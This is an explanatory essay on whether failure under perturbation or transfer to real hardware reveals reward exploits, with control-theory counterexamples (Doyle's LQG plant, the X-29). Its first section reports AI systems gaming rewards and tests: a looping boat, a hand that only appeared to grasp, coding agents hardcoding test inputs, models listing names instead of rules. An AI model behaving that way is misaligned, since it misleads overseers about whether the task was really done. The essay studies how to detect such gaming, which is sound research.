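# Legitimate Strategies That Fail Under Perturbation or Transfer to Real Hardware

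## The test, and what would count as a counterexample

Engineers often use reinforcement learning to train robot controllers and game-playing programs by trial and error in a simulation. Sometimes the resulting solution scores well by exploiting a bug in the simulation or a loophole in the scoring, without doing the job its designers intended. One proposed way to find such solutions is to change the environment slightly, or move the solution to real hardware, and see whether it still works. But some legitimate solutions also fail this test.

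### Policies, simulators and margins

A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. A legged robot's policy might take in joint angles and body tilt many times a second and output motor commands. The *reward* is a number that scores the agent's behavior, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total. Letting a real robot learn by falling over is slow and expensive, so much of this training happens in a *simulator*, a program that computes what the robot's body and surroundings would do next.

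No simulator is exact. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the *reality gap*, which is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, from the *performance gap*, which is the difference in how well a given policy does in the two. The performance gap is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. A policy can do equally well in both environments despite a wide reality gap if it tolerates the differences. Even a narrow reality gap can ruin a policy that depends on the one detail the simulator has wrong.

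Simulators have traditionally run on a single *nominal model*, with one value each for properties such as the robot's mass, friction and motor delay. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this leaves policies highly vulnerable to model errors when engineers move them directly to a robot. Domain randomization, which varies those values during training, is a common remedy but has its own drawbacks. A *perturbation* is any change, deliberate or accidental, to the conditions a solution was built for, such as a heavier load or a command that arrives ten milliseconds late. The *margin* is how far a quantity can move from its nominal value before the solution fails. If a walking policy trained at a friction coefficient of 0.8 starts to fall at 0.6, its margin for a loss of friction is 0.2. A solution with small margins is *fragile*,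 whether or not anyone approves of how it works.

### The robot that slid

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The robot comes from a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet. It could slide because the physics engine let one leg clip into the other, which produced forces with no physical basis that pushed the body along. This is an *exploit*, a solution that scores well by using a mistake in the task, reward or simulator, in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. A *legitimate strategy* is one the designers endorse after learning how it works.

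If the same robot were built in metal, its legs could not occupy the same space, so the phantom forces would disappear and the robot would go nowhere. Failure on the real machine seems to expose the trick because the trick depended on forces that don't exist there.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a recent case that follows the same pattern. Policies for a four-legged robot were trained inside neural networks that had learned to imitate its physics from recordings. Inside those networks, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. When the physics came from outside the learned model, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The recordings contained 10,000 rows of walking and no falls, so the networks could not learn what falling looks like, and training had steered the policies toward situations where the networks' errors worked to their advantage. The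 falls prompted this diagnosis, but establishing it required inspecting the data and the policies' movements inside the networks.

Even a real exploit fails only when a change affects the flaw it uses, so some exploits would survive a move to better physics. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored on average 20 percent above human players. The flaw is in the reward, which counts targets, so more realistic water would not fix it, but moving the targets might. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such surprises, think it unlikely that the agent would have learned to circle if the course had been laid out a little differently.

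### The test in two versions

The *invariance test* is a proposal to treat a solution's failure in a new setting as a sign that the solution was an exploit. The solution must first score well in the environment it was built for. It then runs, with no further training, in a changed version of that environment or on real hardware, which roboticists call *zero-shot transfer*. The new setting must be one that the designers would still call the same task.

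"Sign" can mean two things here. It can mean that a solution that fails is an exploit by definition, which leaves nothing further to find out. Or it can mean that failure makes it more probable that the solution is an exploit. How much more probable depends on the relevant rates.

Versions of the definition have been in use for some years. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. The clearest modern statement is in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). Helff and colleagues gave language models facts about a set of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models just listed the eastbound trains by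 name. An automatic checker that only compares labels accepts both kinds of answer. Helff and colleagues therefore renamed every train and car, left the colors and other attributes unchanged, and rechecked the same answers. The rule still works, but the list fails because the trains it names no longer exist. They call an answer a "reward shortcut" if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. GPT-5-mini produced no reward shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

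The definition is safe in this setting because renaming the objects preserves everything that a proper rule is allowed to mention. A correct rule about colors therefore cannot fail the second check. There is no comparable guarantee when a robot moves from the simulator to a laboratory floor.

It does not quite hold for ordinary software either. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that combine them. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive gap as gaming. Some of what they found was clearly gaming, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs. But weaker models had larger gaps, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every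 tenfold increase in program size. Both results are also what one would expect if many of the agents had tried honestly but could not make the parts of a large program work together. Zhao and colleagues reply, in effect, that the hidden tests demand nothing beyond the written specification, so a compliant program would pass them. That is true, but a program can fall short of its specification without exploiting anything.

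### Why people want such a test

An exploit is defined as a solution the designers would reject if they understood it, and what they would reject is hard to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition with a similar problem. It defines reward hacking as occurring when optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Applying this definition requires knowing the true reward, which designers have usually been unable to write down.

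Asking the designers is slow, and they may not have a ready answer. Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum. One end is a robot arm that was meant to stack one Lego block on another but flipped the block over instead, because its reward measured the height of the block's bottom face. The other end is AlphaGo's Move 37, which startled human Go experts and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues say we have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Designers can also be fooled. In one experiment, people judged from video whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and training produced a hand that only appeared to grasp the object by hovering between it and the camera.

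The invariance test has two serious advantages that any replacement would need to match. First, anyone who can run the solution twice can apply it, without knowing what the designer wanted. A second camera angle would have exposed the hovering hand, and Helff and colleagues stress that their version works on commercial models whose internals and reasoning are hidden. Second, the test can be used in training. When Helff and colleagues trained a model against both the simple checker and the renamed tasks, the gap between the two checks stayed near zero, but it grew in an identical model trained against only the simple checker.

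### From exploits that fail to failures that are exploits

Exploits usually fail when someone patches the flaw they use, but a strategy that fails is not necessarily an exploit, just as a person with a fever does not necessarily have measles. To use the invariance test to infer from a failure that a strategy is an exploit, one also has to know how often legitimate strategies fail.

A second mistake is to treat a move to real hardware like a patch that removes only the flaw. The move changes many things at once, and any of them can break a solution that never used a flaw. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a battery whose voltage drops under load, so that the motors deliver less torque than the simulated ones and a policy that commands rapid acceleration falls short. *Physical AI* (2026) sorts such failures by their source. In a dynamics gap, the simulator has wrong parameters or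 lacks a mechanism. In a distribution gap, training never covered the situations the robot meets. In an objective gap, the simulator counts a result as success when it would not be one in reality, such as a part inserted to the right depth that would not hold in a real fixture. Only the objective gap comes close to implying an exploit, though a policy can also exploit wrong dynamics. In all three cases, an outside observer sees only that the robot worked in simulation and fails on hardware.

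The same problem arises in research on coding agents. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking", since ordinary errors have the same result, so they had a second model read each solution for signs of cheating. Strictly speaking, "not evidence" is too strong. If exploits fail more often than honest attempts do, failure is some evidence of reward hacking, and what matters is how strong that evidence is.

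Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in odds:

odds of an exploit after failure = odds before × (share of exploits that fail ÷ share of legitimate strategies that fail)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of exploits fail under some perturbation and only 10% of legitimate strategies do. A failure then multiplies the odds that a strategy is an exploit by 9, which would raise a probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to about 69% (9 to 4). If 60% of legitimate strategies fail instead, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability from 20% to about 27%. Exploits fail at the same rate in both cases, so failure is much weaker evidence in the second case only because legitimate strategies fail more often.

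Surviving the perturbation keeps more of its value as evidence. It divides the odds of an exploit by 9 in the first case and by 4 in the second. Even when failing the test is nearly useless as evidence of an exploit, passing it may still be quite good evidence against one, at least for the kind of flaw that the perturbation affects.

Few real counts exist, but Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) provide some in *EvilGenie*. They gave three coding agents programming problems with test files the agents could tamper with, held back some of the tests, and had people review the suspicious solutions. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, their percentages work out to nine solutions that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Two were clear reward hacks, three were heuristics that did not solve the problem in general, and four were legitimate attempts, of the sort that miss an edge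 case or run too slowly. Each of those four failed just one hidden test. They were only 4 of the roughly 260 legitimate solutions that passed the visible tests, but they made up nearly half of the failures because legitimate solutions were so much more common. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the starting odds matter as much as the multiplier.

It therefore makes sense to treat failure as one entry in a longer record. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, similarly recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed, how many runs there were, what opportunity the agent had to inspect the tests, and how exploits were defined.

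### Three conditions

A single good counterexample refutes the definitional version. The evidential version is weakened only where legitimate strategies commonly fail, not by isolated counterexamples, however many there are. Hand-picked cases cannot show how often legitimate strategies fail, but they can show which kinds of task make them fragile, and why.

For a case to count, three things have to be true of it:

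1. The designers endorse the solution, knowing how it works.
2. The solution fails after a modest change, one that leaves the task recognizably the same.
3. Its success in the original setting did not rest on a mistake in the task, the reward or the simulator.

Without the first condition, a case might be an exploit that nobody has looked at closely. The second condition rules out uninformative examples, such as a walking robot that falls over when someone doubles gravity, since no one expected it to stay up.

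The third condition is the hardest to apply. Every nominal model is wrong somewhere, and if relying on any inaccuracy counted as resting on a mistake, almost everything designed in simulation would be an exploit. It is more useful to distinguish strategies that succeed because of an error from those that are merely unprepared for one. The sliding robot moved forward because its legs overlapped, and with that error corrected, no strategy is left. A walking policy that stumbles when the battery voltage drops is still a real way of walking, though it was unprepared for the drop.

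Some cases in later sections only arguably meet this condition. A circuit that depends on the physical quirks of one chip may be using a gap in the task or the freedom its designers meant to give it. Some expert video game play relies on programming errors that the players' own rules permit. Whether such an error is a mistake in the task depends on whether the task is the game its programmers intended or the game they shipped.

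## An optimal controller that fails after a small change in gain

In a counterexample from control theory, the nominal model consists of three short equations, and algebra gives the optimal controller. Anyone can then calculate how far the real system can differ from the model before that controller fails.

### Regulators and filters

A feedback controller repeatedly measures what a system is doing and issues a correction. A thermostat does this for room temperature, and an autopilot for an aircraft's pitch and roll. Engineers call the controlled system the *plant*. Its *state* is the numbers that, together with future commands and disturbances, determine what it does next. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed.

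Strong corrections remove a deviation quickly, but they also burn fuel and wear out motors. The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) is a standard way to balance speed against fuel use and wear. The engineer writes a linear model of the plant and a penalty that adds the squared deviations of the state to the squared size of the commands, each weighted by its importance. A known formula then gives the feedback rule that minimizes the total penalty. The rule multiplies each state variable by a fixed number and adds up the results.

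LQR needs the whole state, but sensors usually measure only part of it, with noise. A *Kalman filter* estimates the whole state from these measurements. It runs a model of the plant alongside the real one, compares the predicted measurement with the actual one, and shifts its estimate by a fixed multiple of the difference. That multiple is large when disturbances to the plant are large relative to the sensor noise, because the predictions are then less reliable.

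Applying the LQR rule to the filter's estimate gives the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller, where "Gaussian" refers to the assumed noise. If the model is right, no rule of any kind that uses the same past measurements has a lower average cost. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) describes this result as well established.

### What LQR guarantees

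The *gain* of a plant is how strongly it responds to a command. An aircraft's gain changes constantly because, as Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) point out in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, altitude and speed alter how effective the control surfaces are. Let m be the true gain divided by the gain in the nominal model, so m = 1 when the model is exact. The *gain margin* is the range of m around 1 over which the loop stays *stable*, meaning deviations die away instead of growing. The military flight-control specifications that Lehtomaki and colleagues quote require such margins to cover modeling errors, manufacturing tolerances, aging, wear and maintenance mistakes.

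An LQR controller stays stable if its gain falls by as much as 50% or rises without limit, even in every control channel at once. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, trace the proof to a 1975 master's thesis by P. K. Wong at MIT. A year later Safonov and Athans added a tolerance of 60 degrees of phase, or a sixth of a cycle of delay. Engineers still rely on these figures. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), which deals with a rolling oscillation that some aircraft develop, lists as an advantage of LQR that these margins hold at every flight condition a production design covers.

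But the guarantee assumes that the controller has access to the whole state. It also depends on how the cost function weights the commands. Lehtomaki and colleagues construct an LQR design whose weighting leaves it with almost no gain margin.

By the mid-1970s, LQG had shown signs of being less robust. Safonov and Fan describe a classified design study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. They attribute such disappointing results to neglected stability margins. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) then showed that LQG has no guaranteed margins.

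### Doyle's two-state plant

The proof is a single example. The plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, y is the measurement and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. Without control, the state grows exponentially. The optimal controller minimizes the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets the weight on deviations relative to control effort.

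The LQR formula gives the rule u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). Suppose first that sensors report both state variables without error. The roots of s² + (mf − 2)s + 1 = 0 then determine how deviations evolve, and deviations shrink exactly when mf is greater than 2. Since f is always more than 4, the loop stays stable if the gain halves or increases without limit, as Wong's theorem guarantees. With q = 1, f is about 4.24 and the loop is stable for any m above 0.47.

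Suppose a Kalman filter replaces the second sensor. The filter corrects both of its estimates by d times the error in its predicted measurement, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Its internal model of the plant uses the nominal gain of 1, whatever the true gain m is. When m differs from 1, each command moves the plant and the model by different amounts. The estimates then drift away from the plant's true state, and the controller uses them to compute the next command.

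Four quantities now interact, two real and two estimated, so the equation that decides stability has degree four: s⁴ + a₃s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ = 0. Only the last two coefficients contain m, and both must be positive for the loop to be stable:

a₁ = d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

a₀ = 1 + (1 − m)df > 0

The second condition sets the upper limit, m < 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, both f and d equal 2 + √5, so df is about 17.94 and the limit is about 1.056. If the plant responds about 5.6% more strongly than the model predicts, the optimal controller no longer stabilizes it and the state grows without bound.

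The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A fourth-degree equation must also satisfy a₁a₂a₃ > a₁² + a₃²a₀, where a₃ = d + f − 4 and a₂ = df − 2d − 2f + 6. As the gain drops, this third condition fails before the other two, at m of about 0.92, while the first condition holds down to about 0.875. The controller therefore works from about 8% below the nominal gain to just under 6% above it.

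Because df is in the denominator of the upper limit, larger values of q or σ shrink the margin. At σ = 10¹², d is about a million and the gain can rise by only about two parts in ten million. If q grows as well, the lower limit also approaches 1, so the margin can become arbitrarily small in both directions. Smaller values do not help much, because neither f nor d can fall below 4, so no choice of q and σ lets the gain rise by more than one sixteenth, or 6.25%. As Doyle noted, engineers had often assumed larger disturbances or penalized control effort less in the hope of making a controller less sensitive, but in this example both measures make it more sensitive.

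### Is the example rigged?

The plant is unusual in that the same disturbance directly affects both state variables. A more typical disturbance would enter with the command and directly affect only x₂. The following table compares the two cases, along with LQR and a *PID controller*, the common industrial type that reacts to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The optimal designs all use q = 1. The last column shows how much extra delay each loop tolerates at the nominal gain.

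| Controller | Lowest stable m | Highest stable m | Delay tolerated (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 | no limit | 0.27 |
| LQG, disturbance on both states, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.056 | 0.13 |
| LQG, disturbance on both states, σ = 10¹² | 0.90 | 1.0000002 | 0.25 |
| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.13 |
| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 0.25 |
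| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 | 0.27 |
| PID | 0.33 | no limit | 0.08 |

At σ = 1, the odd disturbance hardly matters, since LQG has almost the same narrow range with the ordinary one. But the type of disturbance does determine whether the margin can be recovered. When the disturbance enters at the input, designing the filter for unrealistically large disturbances restores nearly all of LQR's margin. Engineers do this deliberately and call it *loop transfer recovery*, though the resulting filter no longer suits the actual noise. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), Doyle's counterexample prompted considerable research in the 1980s on restoring the lost margins in this and similar ways.

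The PID row shows that the plant permits wide gain margins. Unlike plants that are fragile under every controller, this one is fragile only under the controller that minimizes the stated cost. The PID controller must have a higher cost on the nominal plant, because the LQG controller's cost is the lowest possible.

The last column makes the controllers harder to rank. The LQG controllers designed for σ = 1 would fail an invariance test that raised the gain by 10%, while the PID controller would pass. If the test instead added a tenth of a second of delay, the PID controller would fail and those LQG controllers would pass. Even the LQG controller that fails after a gain increase of one part in a million tolerates three times as much delay as PID. If failure identified exploits, which of these controllers counted as exploits would depend on which perturbation the tester chose.

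### Trial and error leads to the same place

Doyle chose his plant to make a point, and its controller comes from a formula. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) asked whether a learned policy would have the same weakness. They converted the plant to discrete time with 0.1-second steps, set q and σ to 1,000, and used the negative of the LQG cost as the reward. The optimal controller for this version tolerates only values of m between 0.980 and 1.0007.

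They then searched for a policy with four adjustable numbers, improving it step by step from 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they calculated each policy's expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs. The best policy's expected reward was about 8% worse than the optimum, and the policy tolerated m between 0.963 and 1.011. The search had come close to the optimal controller, including its fragility, with no bug to exploit. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that such a policy might fail when engineers move it from simulation to the real plant, or from one robot to another of the same type, because of ordinary manufacturing tolerances.

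The problem can occur even when the plant would not diverge without control. In a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, which the same paper takes from earlier work, the optimal LQG controller tolerates less than a 1% combined change in gain and phase.

Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much recorded data any algorithm needs to find a good LQG controller. The bound is high for a variant of Doyle's example, where small errors in the model have large effects on cost.

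### Controllers undone by their own coefficients

Doyle perturbed the plant, while Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) perturbed the controller. Their paper, *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, shows by examples that several standard methods of optimal and robust design can produce controllers that lose stability after tiny changes to their coefficients. This is relevant to any test on hardware because chips round numbers and electronic components vary, so building a controller can slightly change its coefficients even if the plant matches its model perfectly.

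In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Mäkilä objected that the problem was already well known, that it came from poorly chosen examples, and that a different design criterion or a different implementation would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four objections. In *Fragility and robustness puzzles* (1999), Mäkilä continued the critique and showed that the controller in their first example was wrong because they had calculated it from an inaccurate intermediate result.

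Almost a decade later, Moreira and Basilio reworked the examples in *Fragility problem revisited* and found a much larger margin for the most dramatic one, a magnetic suspension system. Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure had allowed its controller's coefficients to change by only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent. That measure divides the smallest harmful change by the overall size of the coefficients, the largest of which is about 8 × 10¹⁷, so the result was tiny even though the harmful change was essentially an 80% cut to one coefficient of about 1,468. If every coefficient may vary by the same percentage, the controller tolerates changes of up to 6.58%.

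The first example held up better. Its controller is designed for the largest possible upper gain margin and tolerates a rise in gain to 3.5 times nominal, yet the loop fails if the gain drops by 0.08%. With the corrected coefficients, the loop still fails after a drop of 0.35%, and the coefficients can vary by only 0.14%. Moreira and Basilio blame the design criterion, because raising the upper gain limit for this plant also moves the lower limit toward 1. A controller designed for a balanced margin tolerates gains from 0.75 to 1.50 times nominal and coefficient changes of 14.2%.

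This is a weaker counterexample to the invariance test than Doyle's. The score was meant to measure tolerance of changes in gain, but it counted only increases. A controller that excels at tolerating increases by giving up tolerance of decreases arguably does rely on a mistake in the task.

### Was robustness left out of the task?

Someone could say the same about Doyle's example. No engineer wants a loop that becomes unstable when the gain rises by 6%. The cost function didn't include that requirement, so perhaps the optimal controller exploits the omission, much as the CoastRunners boat exploited a reward that never required it to finish the race.

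This objection is older than Doyle's paper. Safonov and Fan quote Rosenbrock and McMorran, who complained in 1971 that LQG theory ignored the essential requirement that changes in gain "should leave the system with an adequate stability margin". *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) also recalls the criticism that LQG did not directly address matters classical engineers already understood, with gain and phase margins as the usual example. Military aviation had a written requirement for adequate stability margins.

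Venkataraman and Seiler varied the gain at random by up to 40% during training, which widened the margins but raised the cost on the nominal plant. Some of the fragile controller's good score therefore comes from giving up margin, which the cost function does not penalize.

But an exploit has to succeed by means of a mistake, and it is hard to find one here. The nominal plant does have a gain of 1 and noise of the stated intensity, and the controller keeps the state near zero at exactly the cost the theory predicts. The boat, by contrast, never did its job even in the game it was trained on, because its reward left out the race itself. The LQG cost leaves out how the controller would do on a different plant. Every cost function leaves out something of that kind, so the omission alone cannot make a solution an exploit.

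The comparison with LQR makes it harder to dispute that LQG's strategy is legitimate. Both controllers use the same f, minimize the same cost and follow the same rule for turning a state into a command. LQG fails after a 6% rise in gain that LQR survives because LQG has one fewer sensor, and a missing sensor would be an odd reason to call its strategy a cheat.

The missing requirement is also hard to add to the cost function. The obvious fix, penalizing deviations more heavily, narrows the margin further in Doyle's example. Loop transfer recovery works in some cases, but it improves the margin by designing for disturbances that do not exist, whereas the controller that fails was designed for the true noise.

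It is harder to say whether designers endorse the fragile controller. Physicists at the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors face a version of this choice because the feedback loops that hold the mirrors in position also add noise to the measurements. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) use pure LQG to find the lowest achievable noise. The resulting controller is so close to instability that a small change in the instrument could make it unstable, so they add a robustness requirement to get controllers with acceptable margins. They accept the LQG controller as the correct solution to the problem they posed, but they would not install it.

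Anyone who uses Doyle's controller as a counterexample must therefore grant that engineers would endorse it only under some conditions. An engineer who knows the gain to within 1% could reasonably use the version with q = σ = 1, but nobody could use the version with σ = 10¹² on a physical machine. Neither version meets a specification that requires wide margins, as those for military aircraft do, and an engineer who learned this would reject both. Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to check the margins of each design.

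A failure at m = 1.06 shows only that the margin is narrower than 6%. To call the controller an exploit, a defender of the invariance test must also argue that the engineer wanted robustness and forgot to ask for it. That may well be true, but you can't establish it by running the controller twice. You have to know what the engineer wanted, and the test was supposed to make that unnecessary.

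## Unstable aircraft that cannot meet the standard safety margins

Doyle's optimal controller was fragile, but an engineer could have chosen another controller with wide gain margins for the same plant. Some aircraft, however, are so unstable that every controller has small margins with the computers and actuators on board.

### Why anyone builds an unstable aircraft

The lift on an aircraft acts as if it all pushed at one point, the *center of pressure*. When the aircraft pitches up, its lift increases. If the center of pressure is behind the center of gravity, the extra lift pushes the nose back down. If it is ahead, the extra lift pushes the nose further up, and the pitch keeps increasing.

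In a stable aircraft, the lift tips the nose down, so the tail has to push downward to balance it. This downward force cancels some of the lift, and the tail adds weight. Stein (1989) explains in the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, later published as Stein (2003), that these drawbacks shrink as stability decreases. Designers also want instability because it makes an aircraft more maneuverable and quicker to respond to commands. They could get these benefits once they trusted computers to make constant corrections.

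The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, was more unstable than any fighter-like aircraft before it. Its designers wanted slight instability at supersonic speed. But the center of pressure moves backward as an aircraft passes the speed of sound, so an aircraft that is slightly unstable above that speed is much more unstable below it. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) reports a pitch instability of nearly 40 percent on the usual scale, compared with 5 and 8 percent for two earlier unstable aircraft. According to *Linearized Aerodynamic and Control Law Models of the X-29A Airplane* (Bosworth, 1992), a deviation in pitch would double in about 135 milliseconds at one of the worst flight conditions if the controller did nothing.

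### The broomstick

Stein's illustration is a broomstick balanced upright on the hand. If all its mass sits at the top, a small tilt grows in proportion to e^(pt), where t is time and

p = √(g/L)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the length of the stick. The growth rate p is the system's *unstable pole*. For a one-meter stick, p is about 3.1 per second and the tilt doubles every 0.22 seconds. For a 25-centimeter stick, p is about 6.3 per second and the tilt doubles in half the time.

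Most people can balance a long stick, but nobody can balance a very short one. Assuming that a person can make useful corrections at up to about two cycles per second, Stein calculated that the difficulty rises steeply for sticks shorter than a foot and a half. The X-29's unstable pole reached about 6 per second, which corresponds to a one-foot stick. Stein did not expect a pilot to control the aircraft by hand for long.

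A computer can correct much faster than a person, so it can handle the same pole more easily. The difficulty depends on the size of the pole relative to the speed of the whole control loop, and two measures of margin make this comparison exact.

### Phase margin and sensitivity

A sine wave fed into a control loop passes through the controller, actuators, airframe and sensors, and comes back late and either larger or smaller. If it comes back at its original size, with a delay that makes each trip around the loop sustain the next, the oscillation never dies out. The *phase margin* is the extra lag that would bring the loop to this point, measured in degrees of a cycle at the frequency where the wave returns at its original size. Military aircraft are usually required to have a phase margin of 45 degrees, or an eighth of a cycle, and a gain margin of a factor of two.

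The second measure covers gain and lag together. Let L(jω) be the complex number that records how the loop changes the size and timing of a wave of frequency ω, in radians per second. (This L has nothing to do with the length of the stick.) The *sensitivity function* is

S(jω) = 1 / (1 + L(jω))

Its size, |S|, is the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance at that frequency. If |S| is 0.1, feedback cuts the disturbance to a tenth, and if |S| is 2, feedback doubles it. The self-sustaining oscillation corresponds to L = −1, where S becomes infinite. If M is the highest value that |S| reaches at any frequency, then 1/M is the closest that L comes to −1, and simple geometry gives a guarantee:

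phase margin ≥ 2 arcsin(1/(2M))

The true phase margin may be larger, because the loop may come closest to −1 in a direction other than pure lag. To guarantee a phase margin of 45 degrees, M must be at most about 1.31.

### Bode's conservation law

An engineer would like |S| to be small everywhere. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, published a theorem in 1945 that rules this out. In its later form, which covers unstable plants, it states that

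∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable poles)

Only the real part of a complex pole enters the equation. The equation holds for every controller that stabilizes the plant, as long as the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies.

The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. For a stable plant the right-hand side is zero, so suppression at some frequencies requires an equal amount of amplification at others. An unstable plant must have more amplification than suppression. Stein called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, call this trade-off by another common name, the "waterbed effect".

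Nearly all the dirt has to go below a frequency that Stein called the *available bandwidth*, Ωa. Beyond it, nobody can count on the loop to follow a precise response, because real structures bend, actuators lag and computers take time to calculate. The integral runs over infinitely many frequencies, but the engineer can't avoid this limit by spreading the dirt thinly across them. Stein explained that even a thin layer requires a precise response over a very wide range of frequencies.

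### How high the peak must be

This gives a way to estimate the lowest possible peak before anyone has designed a controller. Stein assumed an idealized sensitivity function with three parts:

- Up to a frequency Ω₁, where the aircraft needs good control, |S| rises in a straight line from zero: |S| = Mω/Ω₁.
- From Ω₁ to Ωa, it stays flat at M. Any dip in this range would force a higher peak elsewhere.
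- Above Ωa, feedback has no effect and |S| = 1.

The integral of ln(Mω/Ω₁) from 0 to Ω₁ is Ω₁(ln M − 1). The flat part contributes (Ωa − Ω₁) ln M, and the last part contributes nothing because ln 1 = 0. With one unstable pole p, Bode's theorem therefore requires

Ω₁(ln M − 1) + (Ωa − Ω₁) ln M = πp

The terms in Ω₁ ln M cancel, which leaves Ωa ln M − Ω₁ = πp, and so

M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωa]

For the X-29, Stein used p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωa = 40 radians per second. The exponent is (18.85 + 3)/40 = 0.546, so M is about 1.73. That guarantees a phase margin of only about 34 degrees. The table shows how the result changes with the pole p if Ω₁ and Ωa stay the same.

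| Unstable pole (per second) | Time for a deviation to double (seconds) | Stick with the same pole | Lowest peak M | Guaranteed phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never doubles | none | 1.08 | 55° |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2.5 m | 1.26 | 47° |
| 4 | 0.17 | 61 cm | 1.48 | 40° |
| 6 | 0.12 | 27 cm | 1.73 | 34° |
| 8 | 0.09 | 15 cm | 2.02 | 29° |

Relaxing the performance requirement hardly improves the guaranteed margin. If Ω₁ were zero, so that the controller only had to keep the aircraft from diverging, M would still be 1.60 and the guaranteed margin about 36 degrees. To guarantee 45 degrees with good control up to 3 radians per second, the engineers would have needed an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, twice what Stein thought they had, or an aircraft with a pole below about 2.5.

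### Years of looking for a better controller

Nobody did this calculation at the start. Grumman, which built the X-29, designed the control laws with support from Honeywell, where Stein worked, and several other groups. The teams used automated design methods that hid the limit, so they found out only at the last moment that the aircraft was almost too unstable to control with the given hardware. In the lecture, Stein recalls "pretty heated arguments among some of the design teams" about what one team or another was doing wrong, a passage quoted in Grauer's NASA study, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*.

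Skilled engineers saw controller designs for the X-29 fall short of the robustness requirement, and for years they blamed the designs. No team found a controller that met the requirement. Stein then worked out a realizable version of his idealized loop, which had a phase margin of 35 degrees. The X-29 flew only because its sponsors granted it relief from the requirement.

During flights, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at a gradually increasing rate, and engineers computed the loop's response from the recorded motion. *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests*, a 1987 paper by Gera and Bosworth, describes how this was done on the ground from radioed data. Gera reports that in the first months of testing, the measured gain margins were within 1.5 decibels (about 19%) of the predictions and the phase margins were within 3 degrees. Stein found that the loop measured in flight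 was remarkably close to the one he had derived from Bode's integral.

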